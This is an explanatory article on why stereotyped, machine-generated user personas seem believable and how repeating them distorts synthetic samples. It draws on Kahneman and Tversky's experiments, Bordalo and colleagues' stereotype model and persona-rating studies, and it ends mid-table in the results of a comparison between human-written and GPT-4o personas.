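# Stereotypes in generated descriptions of people: why they seem believable and what they do to synthetic user profiles

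## Synthetic user profiles, and the difference between convincing and accurate

A synthetic user profile is a machine-written description of a user, typically a few paragraphs giving a name, an age, an occupation and some habits and opinions. The user may be invented or real. Companies and researchers produce these profiles with large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and often use them in place of real people, for instance to decide what a product should do, to fill in a questionnaire or to try out a website. Many of the profiles follow stereotypes, such as a retired woman who gardens and fears computers or a young programmer who plays video games. A reader may find such a description lifelike, but that does not show that it accurately represents the people it stands for.

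### Personas before language models

Most synthetic profiles are personas, which are descriptions of invented people meant to stand for a type of user or a member of a population. In AI research, the word can also mean the character that a chatbot adopts ("helpful assistant", "creative writer"). *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) screened out work on chatbot characters before reviewing 81 articles on AI-made personas of users.

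Marketing departments had long worked with abstract customers, but software designers took the idea mainly from Alan Cooper's *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* (1999). Cooper argued that "the user" is elastic, because a programmer can imagine an expert or a beginner, whichever is convenient at the time. Cooper proposed designing instead for one named individual with a job and a car with a scraped rear bumper. These individuals were "hypothetical archetypes of actual users". Designers based the type on their research and made up the name and personal details.

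Cooper thought it "more important that a persona be precise than accurate", because the old arguments start again when a persona is vague. Cooper also used stereotypes on purpose, writing "I am shooting for believability, not diversity." A nurse would be a woman, and a computer technician would be Nick, a pimply 23-year-old from the high-school audio-visual club. Cooper supports the first choice with the fact that most nurses are women, but gives no such fact for Nick's skin or school club, which are included because colleagues will recognise him.

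Pruitt and Grudin (2003) reported in *Personas* that early characters at Microsoft had failed partly because nobody believed in them. Either a committee had obviously made them up, or their link to any data was unclear. Their team responded by adding footnotes that linked each persona's traits to the supporting research. Then, as a separate check on accuracy, the team visited real users who matched a persona in broad outline to see whether they matched in the details too.

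Language models remove most of the labour of creating personas, but researchers now also do less checking. In *Using AI for User Representation*, Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025) collected 83 prompts (the written instructions given to a model) from 27 research articles. The median prompt was 66 words long. Most prompts requested a single persona, and nearly all the resulting personas included demographic attributes such as age or gender. Amin and colleagues reviewed 81 articles and found that 45% contained no evaluation of the personas.

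### What people use the profiles for

Design is still one use. A team reads the persona, argues about what "she" would want, and builds accordingly.

In a second use, a language model receives the profile and answers survey questions as that person. Researchers call the results "silicon samples", and *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) lists political science, economics and marketing among the fields that such simulations might change. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, used to simulate people who answer surveys, talk to chatbots and operate websites and apps.

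Developers also use personas to make synthetic data more varied. If a model writes a thousand maths problems from one instruction, many will look alike, but they vary more if each instruction names a different person. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) drew a billion personas from web pages for this purpose in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) applies the method to training an assistant that offers help unasked. Its thousand adult personas come from a dataset built on US census statistics, and their attributes shape the simulated days. For example, a persona with a dog has pet routines that the assistant can help with. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) points out that personas increasingly shape the data from which developers build the next models, so a stereotype in a profile can affect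 those models as well as a single design meeting.

The last use concerns real people. A chatbot with a memory keeps notes on its user and draws on them in later conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a new memory system for ChatGPT. According to *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026), the system combines what it holds about a user and updates it over time. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reported that the profile includes things the user never typed, and that the user cannot see all of it.

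How much of such a profile is guesswork depends on what one counts. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had told the system. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, ran a harder test. They gave 12 models just three facts about a person and set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model then classified every claim about the person as grounded in the facts, a reasonable single step beyond them, a stereotype, or a fabrication. On average, 42% of the claims were stereotypes or fabrications, with stereotypes making up about a tenth of all claims. The two studies' figures are compatible because Dash counted notes kept after real conversations, while Sun and colleagues counted everything a model wrote about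 a person from three facts. A correct guess still counted as unsupported, so the 42% is a rate of unsupported guessing rather than of error.

### How a language model writes a person

A language model produces text one piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole profile of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

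P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far is "Ingrid is 72, a retired secretary, and spends her afternoons in the". The model might give "garden" a probability of 0.5, "library" 0.1 and "workshop" 0.01 (the figures are invented). Once "garden" is in the text, the model becomes more likely to mention roses and probably less likely to mention a motorbike.

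The probabilities come from training on a vast quantity of text, so they reflect how people write about retired secretaries. This may differ from how retired secretaries live, and the model has no separate record of that. Developers then adjust the model in a further stage called post-training. In a common version, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. A finished profile therefore partly reflects common ways of writing and partly the preferences of the people who compared the answers.

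Some builders let the model decide less of each profile. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a procedure that first draws partial profiles from census data (age, gender, education, occupation, income and a few other attributes), so that the full set of fictitious people has the same statistics as the real population for those attributes. A language model then writes the rest. The procedure does not guarantee that the hobbies, fears and opinions the model adds are accurate.

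### Stereotypes and believability

A stereotype is a widely held, simplified belief about what members of a group are like. The journalist Walter Lippmann brought the idea into social psychology in 1922, and the psychologist Gordon Allport later described it as an exaggerated belief tied to a category. An exaggerated belief isn't necessarily false. In *Is stereotyping inevitable when designing with personas?*, for example, Turner and Turner (2010) asked 51 design students to invent iPhone users. The students made 78.4% of them male, and a 2009 market report put the actual share in Britain at 75%.

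Stereotypicality is how closely a single description matches the stereotype of the person's group. Believability is a reader's judgement that the described person could exist. It depends on the reader as well as the text, so someone who has worked with many retired secretaries may judge a description of one differently from someone who has met none.

People often confuse believability with other reactions to a profile. *The Impostor is Among Us* (Lazik, Katins and colleagues, 2025) separated these reactions by having readers rate different statements. The statement for believability was that the persona appears lifelike, "like an actual person that could exist". Readers also rated whether a human wrote the text. They could tell human-written from machine-written personas to some extent, yet found the two kinds equally believable. The statement for consistency was only that the profile contains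 no conflicting information. A profile can be consistent and still describe someone it is hard to imagine meeting, and real people often contradict themselves. Readers can also find a persona believable without finding it likable. One reader felt sorry for an unhappy persona called Peter and thought he could exist, "not necessarily as a good person, or likable, but real".

### One secretary and a hundred copies

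Here are two invented profiles with the same name, age and former job.

> Ingrid Paulsen is 72 and a retired secretary. She bakes for her grandchildren and grows roses. She has no smartphone because she worries about pressing the wrong thing. When a form has to be submitted online, her son does it for her.

> Ingrid Paulsen is 72 and a retired secretary. She keeps a rowing club's accounts in a spreadsheet and swears at her bank's new phone app. She shares a flat with her sister, has let the balcony plants die, and is taking driving lessons after thirty years without a car.

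The first Ingrid is highly stereotypical. Human experts can write such profiles too; one who wrote personas for Lazik and colleagues described a retired secretary of 72 who gardens, bakes and leaves technology to her husband. The second Ingrid's spreadsheet and dead plants are counter-stereotypical, because they contradict what people expect of her group. The sister and the driving lessons are individuating details, which neither fit nor contradict those expectations. Most readers would probably accept that either woman could exist, but neither they nor the writer can learn from this how many women resemble either one.

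That requires a count. Suppose, again with invented figures, that of every 100 retired secretaries aged 72, 35 have no smartphone, 50 garden, and 20 fit both descriptions. The first Ingrid then accurately describes a fair number of people. Now suppose a company fills a simulated survey with 100 copies of her, changing only the names.

The copies fail on fidelity, which is how well a set of profiles matches the real population in averages, spread, group differences and combinations of traits. All of them lack a smartphone, compared with 35% of the real group. They also have no spread, since the variance of a yes-or-no trait is p(1 − p), which is about 0.23 in the real group and zero among the copies. If the company adds a hundred copies of a gadget-loving marketer of 28, the gap in smartphone ownership between old and young becomes 100 percentage points, though the real gap cannot be more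 than 35. Every gardener in the set lacks a smartphone, compared with only 20 of the 50 in the real group.

A hundred copies of the second Ingrid would be no better as a sample. They would miss the smartphone figure by 35 points instead of 65, but would include no gardeners. Both samples are inaccurate because they repeat a single profile, and the stereotyped profile deserves more attention because a model is more likely to repeat it.

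A reader who judged the profiles one at a time would not catch the fault, because the hundredth Ingrid is as believable as the first. A profile can also match the statistics without being believable. Cooper mentions a parent with 2.3 children, which is exactly the local average, but no such parent can exist.

Fidelity is harder to establish than believability because it requires knowing the real population. Records often give averages but rarely show how traits combine. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* attributes the difficulty of building whole, realistic people from existing datasets to the fragmentation of those datasets. Other measures can be mistaken for fidelity. In a controlled study of 400 trials, *MatrAIx* found that simulated users showed or correctly suppressed their assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. This means that the software followed its profiles, but it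 would score just as well if every profile described the same person. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that personas help surveys mainly when they represent the population in question, and that richer text is not enough.

The effects of stereotypes on the believability and fidelity of generated profiles therefore need to be studied separately. Experiments with readers can settle whether more stereotypical profiles are more believable. Finding out how stereotypes affect fidelity requires comparing whole sets of profiles with the people they are supposed to represent.

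## Why a description that fits a stereotype seems more probable

A reader who meets the first Ingrid, with her roses and her fear of smartphones, rarely has figures on retired secretaries but can compare Ingrid with their idea of one. In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge many probabilities by resemblance. For example, people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely that person resembles its typical member. Kahneman and Tversky called this the representativeness heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and often gives the right answer.

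Judging by resemblance often works, because typical cases tend to be common. Somebody in a police uniform usually is a police officer. Kahneman and Tversky looked for cases in which a judgment based on resemblance conflicts with the statistics.

### Tom W. and the size of the group

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) invented a graduate student called Tom W. A short sketch described him as intelligent but uncreative, fond of order, and with little sympathy for other people. His writing was dull, with corny puns and flashes of science fiction. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A separate group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Another 69 people, who never saw the sketch, estimated the share of American first-year graduate students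 in each field.

The likelihood rankings nearly matched the similarity rankings, with a correlation of 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation between the likelihood rankings and the fields' estimated sizes was −0.65. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the people who estimated the sizes had estimated that 7% of students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education.

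That answer could still be right if the sketch were strong evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sketch fits 10% of computer science students and 4% of students in humanities and education. Of 1,000 graduate students, 70 would be in computer science, and the sketch would fit 7 of them. Another 200 would be in humanities and education, and it would fit 8 of them. Tom would then be slightly more likely to be in humanities and education, even though he is more typical of computer science students. Computer science would be the more likely field only if the sketch fit its students nearly three times as often.

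The psychology students did not think their evidence was that good. Kahneman and Tversky had told them that a psychologist wrote the sketch while Tom was still at school, using projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots. The students' median guess was that predictions from such tests would be right 23% of the time, but they still relied on the sketch. People could use the sizes of the fields when they had nothing else. In a related experiment, participants ranked the fields for a student called Don, knowing only that he was in his first year of graduate school, and their rankings followed the sizes fairly closely (a correlation of 0.74).

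In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that a set of 100 descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that it covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who ignored politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

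The odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high when there are 70 engineers as when there are 30, whatever he is like, because (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44. Someone who would answer 90% when there are 70 engineers should answer about 62% when there are 30. The average answers over all five descriptions were 55% and 50%. One description, of an able and well-liked man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, and the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. Without a description, participants correctly answered 70% and 30%.

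A few lines about a person were therefore enough to make participants disregard a figure they had just read, even when the lines were worthless as evidence. This is a reason to doubt that printing a population figure beside a persona will do much to correct the impression the persona makes.

### Linda and the added detail

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described another invented person. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which of two statements was more probable:

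- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

The second statement won 85% of the votes, but it cannot be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In symbols, where P(B | A) is the probability of B among the cases in which A is true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

The inequality holds because P(B | A) is never more than 1. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers. Even if 19 of those 20 are feminists, there are fewer feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. This is true whatever the real figures are, and whether or not the two traits are independent. The Linda problem is therefore a clearer test than the Tom W. problem, where someone could defend the students' answers by arguing about how informative the sketch was.

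The longer statement appeals because adding feminism to the job makes the description more like Linda. When a separate group of 88 students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled the typical member of each class, 85% placed "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". That ranking is reasonable, but using it to judge probability is a mistake. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the probabilities correctly.

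Training in statistics did little to prevent the error when the two statements appeared in a longer list. Among doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory, 85% ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller, compared with 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics. Practising physicians made the same error about symptoms. Partial paralysis is not typical of a blood clot in the lung, but breathlessness is, and they judged a patient with a clot more likely to have both symptoms than to have partial paralysis. Across all the medical problems, the average error rate was 91%.

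A detail can also make a story more convincing by supplying a reason. Some students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman, Mr. P., by probability. One finding was that he had killed an employee. Other students ranked the same list, except that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Students ranked the version with the motive higher on average, although it excludes killings for revenge, self-defence or any other reason. The first Ingrid's profile also gives a reason when it says that she has no smartphone "because she worries about pressing the wrong thing". This makes her sound more like a particular person, but it fits fewer women, because some women without smartphones dislike the expense or see no use for one.

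### Disputes over the wording

Gerd Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig and other psychologists have argued that many people who "fail" the Linda problem are giving a sensible answer to a different question. A reader who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. "And" is also ambiguous, since an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one of the two. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible. Readers may also assume that the experimenter gave them a character sketch because they were meant to use it.

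Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated some of this and tried several versions of the question.

| Version of the Linda question | People asked | Share who favoured the longer statement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with the shorter one reading "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
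| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |

Clearer wording and statistical training both reduced the error, but neither removed it. Tversky and Kahneman also tested a version of the problem without the words "probable" and "and". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence came up during 20 rolls. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the shorter red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses, but it looks more like the die because it has a larger share of green.

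Asking for counts instead of percentages reduces errors more than any change of wording in the table. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of participants gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 25% when the question described a sample of 100 men and asked how many fitted each description, and to 11% when participants first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the improvement to people picturing individual cases, which lets them see that one group is part of the other.

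Hertwig went further and argued that counts eliminate the effect. He and Kahneman tested this together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James, and found no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and" produces it. Some of the strength of the Linda result may therefore be specific to Linda. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that they had constructed their problems to elicit errors, so the error rates do not show how often people reason this way in daily life.

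Newer experiments support the idea that people rely on a quick impression. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) gave people problems about described individuals and about drawing poker chips from bags. Asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors about individuals but not about chips. Marshall and Meins had found earlier that a character sketch made adults and children of ten and eleven more prone to the error, but made no difference to younger children. We would expect this if the sketch works through stereotypes that people have to learn first.

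Adding a fitting detail made a description more convincing to the students, even though the description then covered fewer people. This matters for synthetic profiles whichever way the students understood "probable". They may have overestimated how likely the description was, or they may have taken "probable" to mean "believable" and found the description more believable with the detail. It would help to ask how many of 100 customers match a persona, but a design team with only one persona in front of it is unlikely to do so.

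### Which traits seem typical

Participants in the Tom W. study read a description and guessed the person's group. A persona's reader usually knows the group already, because the profile begins with an age and an occupation, and judges whether the other traits fit. Explaining that judgment requires knowing what makes a trait seem typical of a group.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that a trait is representative of a group when it is much more frequent in that group than in some comparison group. They asked 105 people whether it was more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times or to vote Democratic, and 65% chose the divorces. Of 102 other people, 83% said that more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often. People could evidently see a trait as typical while knowing that it was the rarer of the two.

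Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, turned this into a model. For a trait *t*, a group *G* and a comparison group −*G*, they define representativeness as a ratio:

R(t) = P(t in G) / P(t in −G)

Traits with a high ratio come to mind first, so people give them too much weight. In one version of the model, the share of the group that people believe has the trait is

believed P(t in G) = P(t in G) × R(t)^θ / Z

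where θ (theta) sets the strength of the distortion, and Z is whatever number makes the believed shares of all the alternatives add up to 1. If θ is zero, people believe the truth.

If 20% of a group and 5% of other people have a trait, the trait's ratio is 4, and the ratio for lacking it is 80/95, or about 0.84. With θ = 1, the trait gets a weight of 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 and its absence gets 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.67, so people believe that 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.67), or about 54%, of the group have the trait. With θ = 0.5, they believe that about 35% do. The trait really is more common in the group than among other people, but with θ = 1 people wrongly believe that most of the group have it.

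Bordalo and colleagues' main real-world example is the belief that Florida residents are elderly. About 17% of them are over 65. The largest group is aged 19 to 44, and its share of the population is nearly as large as in the country as a whole. People over 65 come to mind because theirs is the age group in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States. Red hair comes to mind for the Irish for the same reason, though only about 10% of them have it.

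To test whether the comparison itself changes beliefs, the experimenters kept one group the same and changed the group beside it. They showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 cartoon boys. For some participants, the boys wore the same mix of colours. For others, the boys' green shirts were blue, so only girls wore green. The experimenters rotated the colours in case one was more memorable. Participants looked at the picture for 15 seconds, answered a few unrelated questions, and then said which colour had been most common in each group.

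When the two groups had the same colours, 35% of participants wrongly picked the less common colour, compared with 46% when that colour appeared in only one of the groups. There was actually one more shirt in the more common colour, but participants' average estimate was about half a shirt more in the first condition and 0.72 fewer in the second. The effect is modest and varied across Bordalo and colleagues' experiments. It went in the predicted direction in five of six samples with designs of this kind, and in three of five with a more complicated design. Still, participants had no existing prejudices about cartoon T-shirts, so the comparison between the groups alone must have produced the shift.

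Because stereotypes depend on comparison, a group has no single stereotype. The Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans, but Bordalo and colleagues suggest that "Catholic" would be the more natural stereotype in a comparison with the Scots, because those two groups differ most in religion. Similarly, if a set of personas includes a retired secretary and a young programmer, the secretary may seem to need traits that distinguish her from the programmer, and traits involving computers are an obvious choice.

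### A kernel of truth, and how far it goes

In this model a stereotype usually has a "kernel of truth", meaning that it gets the direction of a difference right but exaggerates its size. Bordalo and colleagues checked this against American surveys in which people stated their own political or moral views and also guessed the views of typical liberals and conservatives or of the two main parties. They made 111 comparisons, some of which used the same question in different years. In 109 of them, people believed the gap was larger than it was, by an average of 0.62 points on six- or seven-point scales.

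The errors were larger on some questions than on others. In one survey, people rated from 1 to 6 how relevant "whether or not someone cared for someone weak or vulnerable" was to deciding right and wrong. Conservatives' average rating was 4.21, but people guessed 3.15. Low ratings most distinguished conservatives from liberals, but most conservatives did not give low ratings. On the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being, the most distinctive conservative answer was also the most common one among conservatives, and people's guess was off by only 0.09.

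Stereotypes therefore mislead most when groups are similar. If two groups have nearly the same mix of traits, whatever distinguishes them must be a small part of at least one group, and the ratio makes that part stand out. If the groups are very different, the distinctive trait is likely to be common too. For example, thinking of Swedes as blond and of Europeans in general as dark-haired is fairly accurate, because most people in each group fit the description. Bordalo and colleagues name ethnic stereotypes about crime and terrorism as a severe case among similar groups, since honest and peaceful people are by far the most common in every group.

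Researchers have long disputed how accurate stereotypes generally are. One tradition in sociology treats them as inherently false and derogatory, produced by prejudice and the interests of powerful groups. The psychologist Lee Jussim and others have pointed instead to studies that compare people's beliefs about groups with data on those groups. Bordalo and colleagues summarise this work as showing that in many studies of race and gender, people's beliefs were roughly accurate, while in others people exaggerated or underestimated the real differences. Exaggeration is more common for age and politics. Bordalo and colleagues also quote the psychologist David Schneider's conclusion that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

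Even the favourable findings are of limited help with synthetic profiles. Many of these studies measure the accuracy of beliefs about a group, but a writer whose belief is accurate can still give every retired secretary the same distinctive trait, as with the hundred copies of Ingrid. Beliefs about age, which shape much of what readers expect of Ingrid, are also more likely to be exaggerated.

### How few people match a whole profile

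A profile rarely stops at one trait. Suppose it contains four, each held by 20% of the group and 5% of other people, and suppose that the traits are independent, so that having one does not make the others more likely. The share of the group with all four is

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.0016

or 0.16%, which is 16 people in 10,000. About 41% (0.80 multiplied by itself four times) have none of the four. Yet the combination is 256 times as common in the group as outside it, since each trait multiplies the ratio by 4. In Bordalo and colleagues' model with θ = 1, people would believe that nearly 9% of the group fit the whole profile, more than 50 times the true share. Each new trait makes the person more recognisable as a member of the group and leaves fewer members who are like her.

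Real traits are not independent. People who garden may also be more likely to bake, and then more than 0.16% of people would have every trait on the list. Only data can show how much such correlations raise the percentage. Chapman and Milham (2006) observed that a persona consists partly of asserted facts joined by "and", as in the published example of Kathleen, who is 33, lives in Seattle, stays at home with two children and drives a Volvo. Each "and" narrows the group, just as it does for Linda. Chapman, Love and colleagues (2008), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Personas as Information*, then counted the people who matched such descriptions.

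They used six market-research surveys, five of computer users and one of information technology administrators, each with between 268 and 10,307 respondents. From each survey they generated 10,000 random descriptions by combining between 2 and 11 answers, such as an age range, a region and a type of job. They made common answers more likely to be selected than rare ones, to avoid needlessly odd descriptions. They then counted how many respondents matched every answer in each description.

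The share of respondents who matched a description fell quickly as attributes were added. Chapman and colleagues looked at descriptions at the 99th percentile, which matched more people than 99% of the others did. In each of the five consumer surveys, even these descriptions matched no more than 0.3% of respondents when they had seven or more attributes, and nobody when they had nine or more. Ingrid's short profile contains about nine facts, counting her age, her old job and the son who fills in her forms.

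This result is limited because a description that fits one person in a thousand will usually match nobody in a survey of 268 people. Also, a computer combined the answers at random, whereas a skilled writer picks traits that go together. Chapman and colleagues left open how much better a designed persona would do, and proposed comparing its matches with those of random descriptions.

Profiles that avoid stereotypes also describe few people. Nine true facts about any real woman would match very few others, and the second Ingrid, with her rowing club and her driving lessons, probably has fewer counterparts than the first. But the first Ingrid encourages readers to see her as a portrait of retired secretaries in general, which few would do with the second.

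### Text that is easy to read

Ease of processing, as well as resemblance, may make a stereotyped profile convincing. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and they have found that people treat it as a sign of truth. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The ratings rose for repeated statements but not for new ones. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied only the legibility of short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Readers were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour stood out from the background. A common explanation is that familiar things are easy to process, so ease feels like familiarity, and people have learned that what sounds familiar is often correct.

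A stereotyped profile is easy to process because each detail makes the next more predictable. After "retired" and "grandchildren", baking and roses are unsurprising, and people read expected words faster than unexpected ones. Susan Duffy and Jessica Keir found this effect with stereotypes in a 2004 eye-tracking study. Readers slowed down when "herself" referred to an electrician, unless the passage had already said that the electrician was a woman.

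Applying these results to profiles is an inference, since Hasher and Reber's participants judged statements of fact and Duffy and Keir measured reading, not belief. Experiments could test whether resemblance or fluency makes a profile believable. If resemblance does, the second Ingrid will remain less convincing than the first however well somebody writes her. If fluency does, clear sentences, a familiar layout or a second reading should make her more believable too. The people who rate answers during training also prefer familiar text, which affects what models write in the first place.

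### When a detail outweighs the stereotype

A single relevant fact about a person can be enough to stop readers from judging them by a stereotype. In 1980 Anne Locksley and colleagues asked students to judge how assertive a man or a woman was. Students who knew little beyond the person's sex expected the man to be more assertive. Those who had read about the person behaving assertively rated the man and the woman much the same.

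This seems to fit the engineers and lawyers, where personal details also had more influence. There, though, Jack's puzzles and carpentry outweighed the number of engineers in the set, because they matched the stereotype of an engineer. A personal detail can thus lead readers to stop relying on what they expect of one group and rely instead on what they expect of another.

Details also have to fit one another. Tversky and Kahneman's other character, Bill, is an unimaginative man who fits the stereotype of an accountant, and most people ranked "an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby" above "plays jazz for a hobby". When the combination was "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby", they correctly judged it less probable than either half. A counter-stereotypical detail is therefore likely to reduce a profile's believability most when it clashes with something else in the description. The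 second Ingrid's spreadsheet contradicts what many readers expect of a woman of 72, but it suits someone who spent her working life in an office.

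## What readers say when they rate generated and human-written profiles

The participants who read about Linda and Tom W. judged probabilities. Media researchers have asked audiences how real a story seems, which is closer to asking whether the person in a profile could exist. Michael Shapiro and T. Makana Chock published three such studies in 2003. In two of them, they varied the typical and atypical details in a soap opera and a news story. Participants found the more typical versions more real, and typicality predicted about half the variance in their ratings. In the third study, participants turned dials to record their judgments from moment to moment as they watched entertainment programmes. Scenes that seemed typical again tended to seem real.

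This relationship is strong, but typicality in these studies is not quite the same as stereotypicality. Viewers consider an event typical if they think it happens often, whereas a stereotype can rest on a trait that people know to be rare, like the Hollywood actress's divorces. The result therefore applies most directly to stereotyped traits that readers believe are common, such as a retired woman's gardening. Viewers also preferred the more realistic parts of dramas but the less realistic situations in comedies, so people don't always prefer what seems real.

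### How a misfit causes doubt

*Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2008) draws on other researchers' experiments to propose an explanation of how people judge realism. In this account, readers follow a story by building mental models of its setting, events and characters. No text supplies every detail, so readers fill the gaps with what they already believe, including stereotypes. In one example, a police officer finds an old woman standing over a corpse in a park. The reader can rely only on a stereotype of an old woman until the story adds a detail, such as the gun she slips into her pocket.

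Readers also tend to accept what they read, because disbelief takes extra effort. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that people they interrupted were more likely to mistake false statements for true ones than true ones for false. Busselle and Bilandzic conclude that audiences rarely judge a story's realism while it makes sense. Viewers don't question a police officer who behaves like a police officer, but if the officer bursts into tears over a stranger's body, they notice and may start to doubt the portrayal.

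Such doubts can come from a conflict with the real world, like a mobile phone in 1960s East Berlin, or from a conflict within the story. Busselle and Bilandzic call consistency with the real world external realism and consistency within the story narrative realism. In several experiments, people read more slowly when a story contradicted itself, for instance when a vegetarian ate a cheeseburger or a green sweater later turned out to be blue. An explanation can remove the conflict. Viewers may accept the phone, for example, if the officer using it turns out to work for a secret agency with advanced technology.

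If this account is right, the first Ingrid convinces readers partly because nothing about her makes them stop and think, whether or not they judge her to be likely. Readers might briefly doubt that the second Ingrid is taking driving lessons at 72, but a reason could settle the doubt, such as wanting to visit a friend in a village without buses. A writer could then make a counter-stereotypical person believable by explaining the unexpected traits.

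The account also raises a problem for studying believability with questionnaires, which prompt readers to make a judgment they might never make otherwise. A designer who skims a persona before a meeting may simply accept it. Attention also affects these judgments. Shapiro and Kim, in *Realism Judgments and Mental Resources*, found that judgments of realism depend on the cues in a story and on how much mental capacity people have to process them.

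### Measuring reactions to a persona

Persona researchers have a standard questionnaire, the persona perception scale, which Joni Salminen and colleagues published in 2020. Its eight parts measure credibility, consistency, completeness, clarity, empathy, likability, similarity to the reader and willingness to use the persona. Readers rate statements such as "The persona seems like a real person" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and researchers average the answers within each part.

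None of the scale's eight parts measures stereotypicality, so a persona can score well on all of them no matter how stereotyped it is. Researchers who want to measure stereotyping have to add their own statement to the scale.

### Ten personas by researchers and ten by GPT-4o

Lazik and colleagues first asked ten people with experience in human-computer interaction research to write one persona each without AI. The writers had worked in the field for 4.65 years on average, though five had never made a persona before. They filled in a template with details such as name, age, occupation, skills, motivations and attitude to technology. Lazik and colleagues corrected the spelling so that typos would not reveal a human author.

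The other ten personas came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Lazik and colleagues prompted the model for ten short personas using the same template, then used a second prompt to expand each one. They kept the first ten it produced, as a hurried design team might.

They then recruited 54 people online, aged 18 to 73 and in various occupations. These readers knew that some of the personas were machine-written but not which ones. Each read all 20 in random order, rated 15 statements about each on a seven-point scale, and explained in their own words why they thought a person or a machine had written it. That makes 300 ratings and 20 explanations per reader, so some readers probably paid less attention towards the end.

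For each statement, Lazik and colleagues averaged a reader's ratings of the ten human-written personas and, separately, of the ten generated ones. They compared the 54 pairs of averages with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they lean in one direction. The test gives a number, Z, that shows how far the result is from what chance alone would be expected to produce. Dividing Z by the square root of the number of readers gives an effect size:

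r = Z / √n

For stereotypicality, the effect size is −2.24 / √54 = −0.305. Negative values mean readers rated the generated personas higher. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

| Quality | Personas with higher ratings | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Generated | −0.599 | below 0.001 |
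| Informativeness for design | Generated | −0.597 | below 0.001 |
| Positivity | Generated | −0.586 | below 0.001 |
| Clarity | Generated | −0.556 | below 0.001 |
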